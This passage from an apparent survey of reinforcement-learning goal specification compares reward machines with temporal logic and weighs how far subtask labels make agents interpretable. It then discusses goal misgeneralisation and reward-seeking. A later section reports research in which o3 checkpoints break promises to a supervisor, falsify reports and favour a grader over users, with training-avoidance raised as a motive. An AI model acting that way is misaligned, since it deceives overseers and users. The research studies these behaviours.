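
$$p\,c+(1-p)\,t$$

A run scores c if the agent brings coffee and t if it doesn't. The designer prefers always getting coffee to never getting it, so c must be greater than t. But the designer is equally happy with coffee on every run and coffee on half of them, so c must equal (c + t)/2, which is true only if c equals t. The same contradiction arises for any language that scores each run and averages the scores, as reward machines and temporal logic do.

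Other languages can express thresholds. One in the comparison calculates a policy's ordinary value, then applies a function to it, such as one that returns 1 for values of at least 0.5 and 0 for lower values. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) describes probabilistic temporal logics, in which a designer can specify that the probability of reaching a failure state should be at most 0.1. Shao chose ordinary temporal logic because a learning agent would naturally maximise the probability of success, and because a fixed threshold makes it harder to guarantee that the agent finds the best policy.

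Specifying how often the robot should repeat an errand requires another language. In temporal logic, "always eventually coffee" means that the deliveries never stop, but one delivery a day and one a century both satisfy it. The long-run average reward per step measures frequency, but it ignores anything that happens only at the start. A robot that breaks every plant on its first day and then works perfectly scores the same as one that breaks none.

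### Is temporal logic stronger than reward machines?

Researchers disagree about whether linear temporal logic is more expressive than reward machines. Shao describes reward machines as equivalent to regular expressions and strictly weaker than linear temporal logic, because they can't express conditions on infinite runs. *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* (2024) also treats the patterns that temporal logic covers as a superset of those that reward machines can handle. But Subramani and colleagues find that each language can express goals that the other can't.

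The disagreement comes from comparing different things. Shao asks which sets of runs a language can mark as successful. "Keep bringing coffee forever" describes a set of infinite runs, and no finite part of a run can confirm success. Subramani and colleagues ask which rankings of policies a language can produce, so they count it as an advantage that a reward machine can give tea a middling reward. In terms Abel and Ho borrow from linguistics, the two comparisons assign different meanings to the same forms.

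A small automaton can check that a robot is at its charger on every second step, whatever it does in between. Pierre Wolper showed in the 1980s that linear temporal logic can't express conditions of this kind, so "strictly weaker" is slightly too strong even for sets of runs.

For tasks that end, the two languages can express similar goals. *Skill Machines* (2022) uses Camacho and colleagues' method for translating several restricted forms of temporal logic, including co-safe formulas, into reward machines. The translation doesn't change which runs count as successful, but discounting can change how policies rank, as it did with the robot's risky shortcut to the office. *Skill Machines* avoids this problem by assuming that the environment is deterministic.

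Discounting also explains most of the difference for tasks that never end. At γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives after step 1,000 keeps less than 0.005% of its value, so with a reward machine, events in the distant future barely affect the agent's discounted return. Shao cites theoretical work from 2024 that translates temporal-logic goals into reward machines with finite memory, provided that the agent maximises its long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum.

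### No best language

Subramani and colleagues conclude that no language is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. Reward machines, temporal logic and long-run average reward can each express rankings of policies that the other two can't. In one language at the top of their diagram, the designer ranks all the policies directly. This language can express anything, but the designer has to work out the ranking. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the languages at the top is practical to optimise in general, though they didn't study this systematically.

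Some languages rank as more expressive because of unrealistic assumptions. One language requires a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, which comes to 746,496 functions for the office with 432 states and four actions. Another requires distinguishing returns that differ by less than any computer can store.

The comparison also covers only finite environments, a fixed discount factor and policies without memory, which choose each action from the current state of the environment alone. The memory restriction fits subtasks poorly, because an agent trained on a reward machine normally sees the machine's state and so remembers what it has done. Subramani and colleagues point out that every "no" in their comparison still holds when policies have memory, but some of the "yes" results don't. For example, one language ranks policies by how often they make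 each move. It can express any goal that a reward machine can when policies have no memory, but not when they have it, because two policies can then make the same moves equally often in a different order, and a reward machine can reward one and not the other.

They also question how useful the extra expressiveness is. Suppose an environment has finitely many possible runs and a designer judges policies only by the probabilities of those runs. Any ranking of policies that doesn't come from averaging a score over runs then violates continuity or independence, two of the conditions for rational preferences that Bowling and colleagues list. For example, the goal of bringing coffee on half of all runs violates independence. A supplier contracted to make 95% of its deliveries on time does have a threshold goal, but it would probably still prefer 99% at no extra cost.

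## Whether subtasks let people read an agent's goal

A list such as "get coffee, get mail, go to the office" is easier to read than a column of numbers, and many researchers see this as a reason to build agents from subtasks. But people who work with an agent need to understand its behaviour as well as the designer's notes. An agent is interpretable in this sense if a person can say what it is trying to achieve and predict what it will do next. A person can have one of these abilities without the other. Someone may know that a robot is fetching coffee but not which way it will turn, while someone who has seen it turn left at the same corner fifty times can predict the turn without knowing why it happens.

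### Why a value is hard to interpret

Ringstrom and Schrater argue in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* that people should be able to read an agent's planning as a set of events it might cause. A value fails this test because it adds rewards and costs into one expected total and keeps no record of where the total came from. Suppose a robot's value in some state is 5, with a discount factor of 0.99. Any of these futures would produce that number:

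| What lies ahead | Calculation |
|---|---|
| A certain reward of 5 on the next step | 5 |
| An even chance of 10 or nothing on the next step | 0.5 × 10 |
| A certain reward of 10 on the seventieth step | 10 × 0.99⁶⁹ |
| A 60% chance of 15 and a 40% chance of a penalty of 10 on the next step | 9 − 4 |

Someone who sees only the value 5 can't tell whether the robot is about to do something safe, gamble, or set off on a long trip. Anyone can calculate the value from the record of endings that Ringstrom and Schrater's method keeps, but nobody can reverse the calculation.

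They accept an exception when chance plays no part, there is a single goal, and every step has the same penalty. Dividing the total penalty by the penalty per step then gives the number of steps to the goal. The coffee-and-mail robot's reward table also gives the number of steps if the office has no risks. Delivery is the only reward, so a value of 0.878 can only mean that delivery is 14 steps away.

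This argument applies to values but not to reward tables. The designer's table for the errand has a row for entering the office with coffee and mail, which identifies the event as clearly as the list of subtasks does. Subtasks have the advantage only when a person looks inside the agent, where a reward agent stores a value and a subtask agent stores how each subtask is likely to end. Even then, Ringstrom and Schrater rely on demonstrations. In one gridworld, where the agent moves in the intended direction 80% of the time, coloured maps show the probability that each subtask ends in success or failure on each square. The maps look clear, but they didn't measure how well people read them.

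### Making rewards easier to read

Since the ambiguity comes from adding everything up, a designer can reduce it by keeping the parts separate. In reward decomposition, the designer splits the reward into named components and the agent learns a value for each. It still chooses actions by their total:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s, and Q_c is the part of it that comes from component c. The equation holds because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages.

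Suppose the coffee-and-mail robot has both items and is at a fork. The short route to the office takes two steps past the plants, with a 10% chance of a slip on the first step. The other route takes 16 safe steps. The robot gets a reward of 1 for delivery and −1 for a slip, and a slip ends the run.

| Component | Past the plants | Around them |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0.891 | 0.860 |
| Plants | −0.100 | 0 |
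| Total | 0.791 | 0.860 |

The totals are enough to predict that the robot will go around. The components also show that it does so because the delivery advantage of going past the plants is too small to make up for the risk. A person could work out from the table that the robot would take the short route if the designer dropped the penalty.

The components also remove some of the ambiguity in the value of 5. In the last of the four futures, they would be 9 for the reward and −4 for the penalty. If a component covers a single event that can happen only once, dividing its value by the reward for that event gives the event's probability, slightly reduced by discounting. The −0.100 for the plants therefore corresponds to a 10% chance of a slip. A decomposed reward still doesn't show where or when the event would happen. It also helps only if the designer chooses clear components, because one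 called "comfort" could cover almost anything.

Designers can combine this method with subtasks. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes work by Rietz and colleagues that uses both. The hierarchy of subtasks helps explain the policy as a whole, and the reward components help explain single actions.

A reward that a neural network has learned from human judgements is harder to read because there is no table. An inspector can feed the network different situations and look at the rewards it gives, but these may include the kind of bonuses Abel and Ho describe, which don't affect the ranking of policies. Suppose squares six, five and four steps from the office have scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and each move earns the discounted score of the new square minus the score of the old one. From five steps away, moving closer earns 0.094, waiting earns −0.005 and moving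 away earns −0.104. The inspector might conclude that being near the office is part of the goal. Subtracting the bonuses leaves 0 for all three moves and a reward only for delivery.

With a real network, the inspector would have to search for scores that simplify the reward, and there may not be any. The simplified reward would also describe only the specification, not the goal the agent learned.

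### The case for subtasks

Defenders of subtasks need to show more than that "get coffee" is plain English. When an agent displays its current subtask as a label, people can use it to read the agent's goal only if four premises are true:

1. The label means something to people.
2. The label governs what the agent does.
3. The label settles enough of the behaviour to support a prediction.
4. The label leaves out nothing that matters.

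### Do the labels mean anything to people?

Dividing an agent into a manager and a worker doesn't by itself produce names for the subtasks. The manager may send the worker a subgoal such as (0.3, −1.2, 0.8), numbers that the network learned to use because they helped it earn reward. The worker can act on them even though no person knows what they stand for. Klissarov and colleagues say that only some hierarchical methods produce interpretable behaviour. They compare the forces at a robot's joints, which are hard to interpret, with skills such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor". The skills are easier to follow mainly because each has a meaningful name.

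Saulières lists 54 works in which people can read the policy directly. Hierarchical policies are the largest group, with 20 works, followed by rules with 12 and decision trees with 10. Only 12 of the 20 hierarchical works focus on interpretability, and in four of those the researchers describe policies with symbols or natural language that people can understand. The share that focuses on interpretability is probably lower among hierarchical methods in general, because Saulières selected works that aimed at explanation or seemed relevant to it. Researchers originally developed hierarchical methods to improve performance and generalisation.

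People can also find and name subtasks after training. Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots*, look for states that a trained agent can hardly avoid on its way to the goal. They test each state on the agent's best path in a learned model of the environment:

1. Start in that state and take several random actions.
2. Follow the agent's policy from wherever those actions lead.
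3. Check whether the agent passes through the original state again before it reaches the goal.
4. Repeat many times. The share of runs that return to the state is its importance.

In the gridworld, the agent has to pick up a key, go through a door and reach a green square. Importance was high around three events: picking up the key (step 7), going through the door (steps 14 to 16) and reaching the square (step 20). The method selected these events as subgoals, although nobody had given the agent a list of subtasks. Because the method starts from the trained policy, it describes what the agent does, not just what the designer asked for.

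However, the method can miss important choices that the agent can't revisit. Sakai and colleagues give the example of choosing the right interchange on a highway. The choice matters a great deal, but a car that takes a random exit doesn't come back to the interchange, so the interchange gets a low score.

### Do the labels govern behaviour?

A familiar word can still mislead people if the agent uses it to mean something else. Suppose a manager and a worker train together and share the reward for delivery. The manager could learn to send "mail" whenever the robot needs coffee, and the worker could learn to fetch coffee whenever it receives "mail". They would receive the same reward as a pair that used the words normally, so the reward does not favor the ordinary meanings.

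Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals*, prevented such a private code by fixing the worker's understanding of language first. They collected data from pairs of people in a simulated 3D world. One person typed instructions, and the other controlled an avatar that followed them. In the test tasks, the avatar had to reach an apple behind a gate, which opened when the avatar put an object of the right colour on a sensor. The researchers trained the agent in stages:

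1. A low-level agent learned to imitate how people carried out instructions.
2. The researchers froze this agent, so later training couldn't change how it responded to words.
3. A high-level agent learned to write the instructions, partly by imitating people and partly by trial and error with the task reward. It wrote a new instruction every eight time steps.

The high-level agent could succeed only with instructions that the frozen agent could follow. The full system learned two easy tasks and two hard ones that included distracting objects. An agent without a hierarchy, trained on the same data, learned only the easy tasks. A high-level agent that learned only by imitation or only by trial and error failed at all four, at least within the training time allowed.

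The evidence that people can read this agent's goal is weaker. Ahuja and colleagues presented an example episode with sensible instructions and counted the most common ones. "Drop it" appeared more often in the hard tasks, possibly because the high-level agent was correcting the low-level agent's mistakes. They did not ask people to predict the avatar's next move from the instructions.

Freezing also doesn't guarantee that every instruction keeps its ordinary meaning. Suppose the frozen agent turned around whenever it received "drop it" with nothing in its hands. Since trial and error rewards useful effects, the high-level agent could learn to write "drop it" when it needed the avatar to turn. Imitating people would discourage this but might not prevent it.

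The subtask labels in training records can also misstate what the agent chose. In *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Automatically Learning to Compose Subtasks*, a robot on its way to the office often picks up coffee by accident. The training algorithm then records "coffee" as the high-level policy's choice, even if the policy had chosen "office". This relabeling helps the agent learn that coffee matters, and without it the agent had trouble learning even the simple coffee errand.

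Agents built on language models can write their plans in ordinary English, so people can easily understand the labels. It is harder to tell whether the plan governs the actions. In Ahuja and colleagues' system, a separate frozen agent carries out the instructions. If a single language model both writes the plan and chooses the actions, further training can change both together, and the model may choose an action for reasons that never appear in the plan.

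A plan that matches the behaviour is only weak evidence that the plan guided it, because the model could have produced both from the same hidden cause. Researchers can test the connection more directly by editing the plan. If they change "mail first" to "coffee first" and the agent still fetches the mail first, the written plan didn't determine the order. If the agent switches, the plan had some influence, at least in that case. Researchers would need to repeat the test in situations where following the plan reduces the agent's reward, because that is when people most need to know whether it will do what it wrote.

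### Do the labels settle what happens next?

A label that governs the agent's behaviour may still be too general for people to predict what the agent will do next. A reward machine for the looser coffee-and-mail errand shows which orderings of the subtasks earn the reward, but not which one the agent will follow. But in the 2024 work on composing subtasks, the high-level policy picks the next subtask, so a person who can see its choice knows whether the robot is going for coffee or mail.

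The same system explains the agent's behaviour in three parts: the subtasks it has finished, the subtask it is trying to finish now, and an estimated plan for the rest. The first part is a record of events, and the second comes directly from the high-level policy. The estimated plan is less reliable. The system searches a tree of subtask sequences from training and returns the shortest one that starts with the current subtask and led to a reward. This search doesn't use the high-level policy, so the agent may not follow the plan.

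For coffee and mail this hardly matters, because once the robot has coffee, the shortest way to finish is mail and then the office. Another test task requires the robot to collect four packages, in any order, before it goes to the office. After it chooses the first package, it can collect the other three in six orders, all of the same length. If the tree contains all six, the search has no basis for returning the one that the agent will follow. The explanation would be right about the current subtask but could be wrong about the subtasks after it.

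The high-level policy also chooses a subtask again at every step, so the current subtask can change before the robot finishes it. A designer could make the labels more predictive by requiring the robot to finish each subtask before starting another, but the robot would respond more slowly to changes.

Even when the subtask doesn't change, it doesn't determine most of the agent's individual moves. If the mail room is six squares east and four squares north of the coffee machine, there are 210 shortest routes between them across an open floor. How much detail a subtask label needs depends on what the person wants to predict. Someone who only wants to know when the mail will arrive doesn't need to know the route, but someone standing in the corridor does, in order to decide whether to step aside.

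### What do the labels leave out?

A subtask label can be accurate without showing the larger goal. In one variant of the four-package task, the robot earns 1 for each package it brings to the office and a bonus of 5 if it brings all four. The robot is meant to collect all four, for a total of 9, but the other learning methods in the comparison tended to learn to collect individual packages. A robot that will stop after one package and a robot that will collect all four could both begin with the label "package A", so a person could not tell from that label whether the robot would collect the rest.

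Explanations built from subtasks also can't include events outside the designer's vocabulary. For the coffee-and-mail errand, that vocabulary consists of coffee, mail and the office. If the office had plants, a robot that avoided them and a robot that trampled five of them could have the same explanation. The designer can add "plant" to the vocabulary, but has to anticipate the problem.

Klissarov and colleagues make a related point about software, where abstractions help people see the broader picture but can obscure important details. They also describe a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors, which may fail if a door is stuck and needs an unusual push and jiggle. A person who sees the label "open door" would have no warning of this, because the label is the same for every door.

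A label can also leave out what the agent is responding to. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found an example in Pong, a video game in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The computer opponent always follows the ball, so its paddle is a good guide to where the ball is. Agents trained in the ordinary way scored well, and maps of the parts of the screen that influenced their choices looked sensible. But when the researchers hid the opponent while leaving it active, the agents couldn't even catch the ball, because they had learned to rely on the other paddle. The label "move to the ball" would have described their behaviour well in ordinary games, but it would have been a poor basis for predicting what they did when the opponent was hidden.

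The researchers then built agents that make decisions using quantities people can read. The program lists the objects on the screen and their properties, calculates relations such as distance and speed, and uses them to choose an action. A small neural network learns the last step, and the researchers convert it into a decision tree that people can inspect. This let them see that the agent was using the opponent's position, and they corrected the problem by removing that information from its inputs.

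Delfosse and colleagues found the mistake by using names for the objects and relations that affected each action, rather than subtasks. They assumed that the program could already identify the objects. Their result suggests that to predict how an agent will behave in a new situation, a person may need to know what it responds to as well as which subtask it is on. The demonstration was by experts who built the system, so it doesn't show how often other people would spot such a problem.

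### Experiments with people

Das, Kim and Chernova (2022), in *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, tested whether people make better decisions when an adviser states the purpose of each action. Participants played a restaurant game in which they had to prepare several meals and deliver each one on time. A computer adviser suggested the next action in one of three forms:

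| Form of advice | Example |
|---|---|
| Action only | Chop the tomato. |
| Action and the later steps it makes possible | Chop the tomato for the salad meal or pasta meal or veggie burger meal. |
| Action and subgoal | Chop the tomato for the salad meal. |

For each form, one group had an adviser that was always right, and another had one that was right about 85% of the time. A seventh group had no adviser. The researchers recruited 120 people online and excluded those who made no effort to play, which left 105, or 15 in each group. After two practice rounds, participants played two games with their adviser and a final game without it. The researchers had told them that some suggestions might be poor.

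With the unreliable adviser, all three groups followed good suggestions at similarly high rates. Those who saw subgoals avoided more of the bad suggestions, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two games. With the reliable adviser, in both games, people who saw subgoals delivered their meals with significantly less delay than people who had no adviser. In the final game, the two groups that had previously seen subgoals had the lowest delays. When participants compared the forms of advice directly, they preferred advice with subgoals.

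The result in the final game suggests that people learned something about the task and weren't just following better-worded instructions. The result for bad advice bears more directly on whether people can catch an agent's mistakes, but it is less certain because each group was small and the effect was clear in only one game.

The kind of mistake tested also favoured subgoals. The researchers created each bad suggestion by replacing the right action with one for a meal that was due later. The subgoal then pointed to the wrong meal, so a player who knew that the salad was due first had reason to question advice about the burger. If the adviser had suggested a bad action for the right meal, such as taking the soup off the heat too early, the subgoal would have looked correct. The experiment therefore shows that people can use subgoals to detect an error in priorities, but not that subgoals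 help with other errors.

The adviser was also a planning program, not an agent that had learned from rewards. The researchers wrote its subgoals in advance, and software matched each action to the meal it was for, so the labels were meaningful and accurate by design. Das and colleagues measured what people gain from good labels, but it is often unclear whether a trained agent's labels are good.

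Sakai and colleagues tested explanations of a trained agent with 60 people. Participants saw the agent's starting position in each gridworld but not the positions of the key and the door. In one environment they then saw every step on the agent's path, in another the steps the method had selected as subgoals, and in a third steps picked at random from the path. They rated whether they could predict the agent's route, whether the explanation was succinct, and how good it was overall.

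Subgoals got higher ratings than random steps on all three questions, and people found them more succinct than the full path. But the average rating for predicting the route was only 3.38 out of 5, and Sakai and colleagues conclude that people who want to understand the whole process should see the whole path. Overall ratings correlated strongly with predictability (0.74) but hardly at all with succinctness (0.08). Brevity seemed to matter only once people felt they could predict the route. Among those who did, succinct explanations averaged 4.07 overall, compared with 3.23 for less succinct ones.

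In a second experiment, participants saw the agent's actions so far, its next action, and one or more of its remaining subgoals. They rated how well they understood the reason for the next action, and the average was above 4. Subgoals may therefore be better at explaining why an agent is doing something than at showing exactly how it will do it. Participants answered different questions in the two experiments, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

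These ratings measure how well people think they understand the agent. Nobody tested whether participants could draw the agent's route or predict its next move, and people can be confident in a wrong prediction. Participants also knew from the start that the agent had to get the key, go through the door and then reach the goal. The explanations showed them where those events would happen, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether subgoals can reveal an unknown goal. The ratings that Qian and colleagues collected for their delivery and cooking agents don't answer that question either, because participants had already read the instructions and rated how well the agents followed them.

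Neither Das and colleagues nor Sakai and colleagues included a group that saw rewards, so their results don't show that subgoals are easier to use than a reward split into named parts. A more direct experiment would stop a trained agent partway through a run, show some people its current subtask and others the named parts of its reward, and count how often each group correctly predicted the next event. It should include agents whose labels are wrong, since a clear label could make people more confident in a wrong prediction.

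## The goal a trained agent ends up pursuing

Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely but doesn't copy the specification into the agent, so an agent's labels can be wrong. Suppose the coffee machine stands under a window in every office where the coffee-and-mail robot trains. A robot that heads for coffee machines and a robot that heads for windows earn the same rewards, so we can't tell them apart from the training record. They behave differently only in an office where the machine stands somewhere else.

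Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a well-known case from a video game in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. During training, the coin the agent was meant to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent still acts competently in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. It differs from reward hacking because an agent that runs past the coin loses reward.

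Rewarding each step of a sequence doesn't rule this out. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, with a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. The agent trained alongside an expert partner, and it could earn as much by following the partner as by knowing the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and collected penalties.

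### Goals left over from earlier training

If several goals fit the same record, the agent's history may help to predict which one it learns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object of a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching the object gave a reward of 1 and ended the run, and every other step gave a reward of −0.1. They first trained twelve agents on one object each, then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy on a second object, red or black, which produced 96 more agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

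The researchers tested all 108 agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs and 100 runs per pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first. Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose, yet the choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, the researchers scored each object, much as chess ratings score players. The scores correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage also persisted through the second, even when the two objects had nothing in common.

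Brown and Young explain these patterns with a small model. An object's value to the agent is the sum of the values of its features, and training on an object raises those values until the total reaches a fixed level c. If all features are equally easy to learn, a stage of training changes the list of feature values w as follows:

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{c - \phi\cdot w}{\lVert\phi\rVert^2}\,\phi$$

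Here φ has a 1 for each feature of the training object and a 0 for every other feature. The fraction is the object's shortfall divided by its number of features, so each feature gets an equal share. With c = 2 and all values starting at 0, the model gives:

| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Value of a red cross | Value of a black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
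| Black cross only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

The agent in the last row has just finished training on black crosses, but it values a red cross more than a black one. The cross shape appeared in both training stages and gained value in each. Because the shape already had value when the second stage began, black gained only half the value it otherwise would have. The trained agents showed both effects.

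The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others and training on one feature to affect the value of another. With 57 fitted numbers, it predicted the choices of 298 agents, including some that had trained with a distracting object in the maze. A version that used only the last stage did worse. A version that left out the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. The evidence comes from one kind of network, one learning algorithm and one training run per agent.

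### Whether the learned goal is reward

Reward itself fits every training record, since an agent that pursued nothing else would also score well. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that trained agents will nevertheless not come to value reward above all else. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. A later note limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from experience without a model of the environment. In the simplest one, REINFORCE, each action leads to an update of the form

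$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,G\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

where θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy's network, α is the learning rate and G is the return that followed the action. The gradient term gives the direction that makes action a more likely in state s, and the return sets how far the numbers move. The network doesn't need to receive the return as an input or to represent it at all.

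Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a bin. The robot's network is processing the trash and the bin when the reward arrives, so the update strengthens computations about trash. The robot may later work out that the button triggers updates. But no update has strengthened a plan to press the button, so Turner sees no reason for the robot to seize it. A robot that cares about trash would even have a reason to avoid the button, because rewarding itself for pressing it would turn it into a robot that no longer collects trash.

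Turner argues that selecting for agents that earn a lot of reward need not produce agents that care mainly about reward, just as evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that care mainly about reproductive success. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets reward only when it reaches a red object, the algorithm selects equally for reaching red objects and for getting reward.

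Another objection is that some reinforcement-learning algorithms provably converge to the policy with the highest return, but the proofs require the agent to try everything or the algorithm to know the consequences already. In Turner's example, a convergent algorithm would force an agent to cross the world to take a very rewarding drug. An agent in the real world can't try everything, and would soon destroy itself if it attempted to.

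These arguments show that training doesn't have to produce a reward optimizer. They are weaker evidence that it won't, because when pursuing red objects and pursuing reward lead to the same behaviour, training doesn't select against pursuing reward. Much then depends on what the agent represents before training begins. Turner sees no particular reason to expect early thoughts about reward, any more than early thoughts about the colour of the room's walls. That is plausible for a network that starts from random numbers, but a language model has usually been trained on text about graders and rewards before its reinforcement learning starts. Turner says the essay doesn't analyse that case, and concedes that a broad set of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, since they would be useful in all of them.

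*Physics of RL* turns this last possibility into a mathematical toy model. It divides a language model's runs into those in which the model reasons about how to get reward and those in which it just does the task. Let p be the share of the first kind, and let u and v be the average rewards of the two kinds. The core of the toy model resembles the replicator equation from evolutionary biology:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p\,(1-p)\,(u-v)$$

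Reward-seeking spreads while u is greater than v. But practice also raises v, and does so faster when more runs use the direct approach, so in a single environment the direct approach may catch up in time. Adding environments favours reward-seeking if it has an advantage on average and carries over to new environments at least as well as direct skills do. In the simulations, each tenfold drop in the starting probability of reward-seeking can be offset by multiplying the number of environments by a roughly constant factor.

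The toy model assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help an agent that reasons about reward, which is probably unrealistic, according to the essay. One commenter suggests adding a disadvantage for the extra reasoning that reward-seeking requires. If reward-seeking works only when the agent already has the skill for each task, training would do better to improve the skill and skip that reasoning.

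Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several training pipelines. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect that can decide the outcome when two strategies earn the same reward, because training amplifies whichever one the model already used more.

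Some general-purpose goals other than reward would also survive training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several, such as pursuing the return credited to a single action instead of the reward for the whole run, and argues that reward-seeking has no special status compared with them.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues tested for reward-seeking in checkpoints, or saved copies, of OpenAI's language model o3. The checkpoints came from four points in one reinforcement-learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. A model that tries to please its grader and a model that tries to do what its users want behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the users want. The researchers therefore gave the models false beliefs that set the two against each other:

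1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, about a world in which the grader prefers one thing and users prefer the opposite. For example, the grader might like single quotation marks in program code and users double ones.
2. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared how often each used single quotation marks.

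Changing only the models' belief about the grader didn't work in early trials, because the models inferred that other people shared the grader's taste. When the grader and other people have opposed preferences, a model can't satisfy both. The documents describe only those preferences, so they give the model no example of an AI's behaviour to imitate.

The researchers first tried the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method mostly identified the party each version was trained to please, but on three of four evaluations the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. For o3, they compared the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law in pairs, on three points of coding style and 14 sets of tasks. On average, later checkpoints favoured the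 grader more, while results for pairs without the grader changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

They also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish the job without the tool. The figures below show how often each checkpoint broke its promise:

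| Checkpoint | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Switching the model's belief multiplies the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and about 68 for the late one. The 87% rate is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. The large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

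These results weaken Turner's conclusion for language models, though they don't contradict the essay. The o3 run combined the two conditions Turner had left open, a pretrained language model and varied tasks. The choice of quotation marks is cleaner evidence than the broken promise, because breaking the promise also finishes the task, while quotation marks don't affect whether a program works. But Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, whatever its reason. That could include a model that values something else and pleases the grader to avoid being changed by training. A comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* therefore rejects calling o3 just a reward-seeker and says instead that "we can't tell what it is".

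The effect may also depend on the training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. But Højmark and colleagues found that two models that others had trained to cheat on tests were more sensitive to the grader than the original versions. For one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 15 and 2.

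### Subgoals inside agents trained on reward

An agent can also divide a task into parts without a designer's list. Researchers have studied this in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network that had learned the game without a built-in planner. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to predict which way the agent would next step onto each square and which way it would next push a box off it.

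The probes recovered routes the agent had not yet taken. When the researchers edited the network's activity to represent a different route, the agent's behaviour changed to match, so the internal plan was guiding its moves. The network seemed to extend its plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In an earlier study, *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) also used probes to steer an agent. They found that the agent sometimes paced in circles at difficult positions, which gave it extra time to compute.

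The usual Sokoban reward includes a bonus for each box on a target, so these agents got feedback on that subtask before the puzzle was solved. They still had to learn what order to place the boxes in and which routes to take. Their plans are about boxes and squares, which fits Turner's account at least as well as the idea that the agents represent reward and plan to get it.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to redirect the goal of a simulated mouse that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, so a single phrase such as "find the cheese" would not have described what it had learned. The researchers found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese's position.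 Editing them could send the mouse towards places with no cheese, but only some of the time. The network stored the cheese's position in several places, and the mouse still tended to go to the corner.

### What a list of subtasks narrows

A designer who uses subtasks can specify part of the goal by hand instead of having the agent learn it. If handwritten code sets the order of coffee, mail and office, the robot can't learn a different order. A reward machine that keeps running after training also limits the damage from a badly learned subtask. For example, the robot's coffee policy may have learned to go to the window, and then someone moves the coffee machine. The robot reaches the window, the reward machine detects no coffee, and the errand stays at its first step. A robot that had learned the whole errand as one route might continue to the mail room and arrive at the office without coffee.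 With the reward machine, a person can also see which subtask failed, as long as the coffee detector still works.

Between those checkpoints, the coffee policy can go wrong in the same ways as any other learned policy. It might follow a colleague who usually wants coffee at the same time, or head for a red light that every machine happens to have. Finishing the subtask a thousand times in similar offices wouldn't rule out either.

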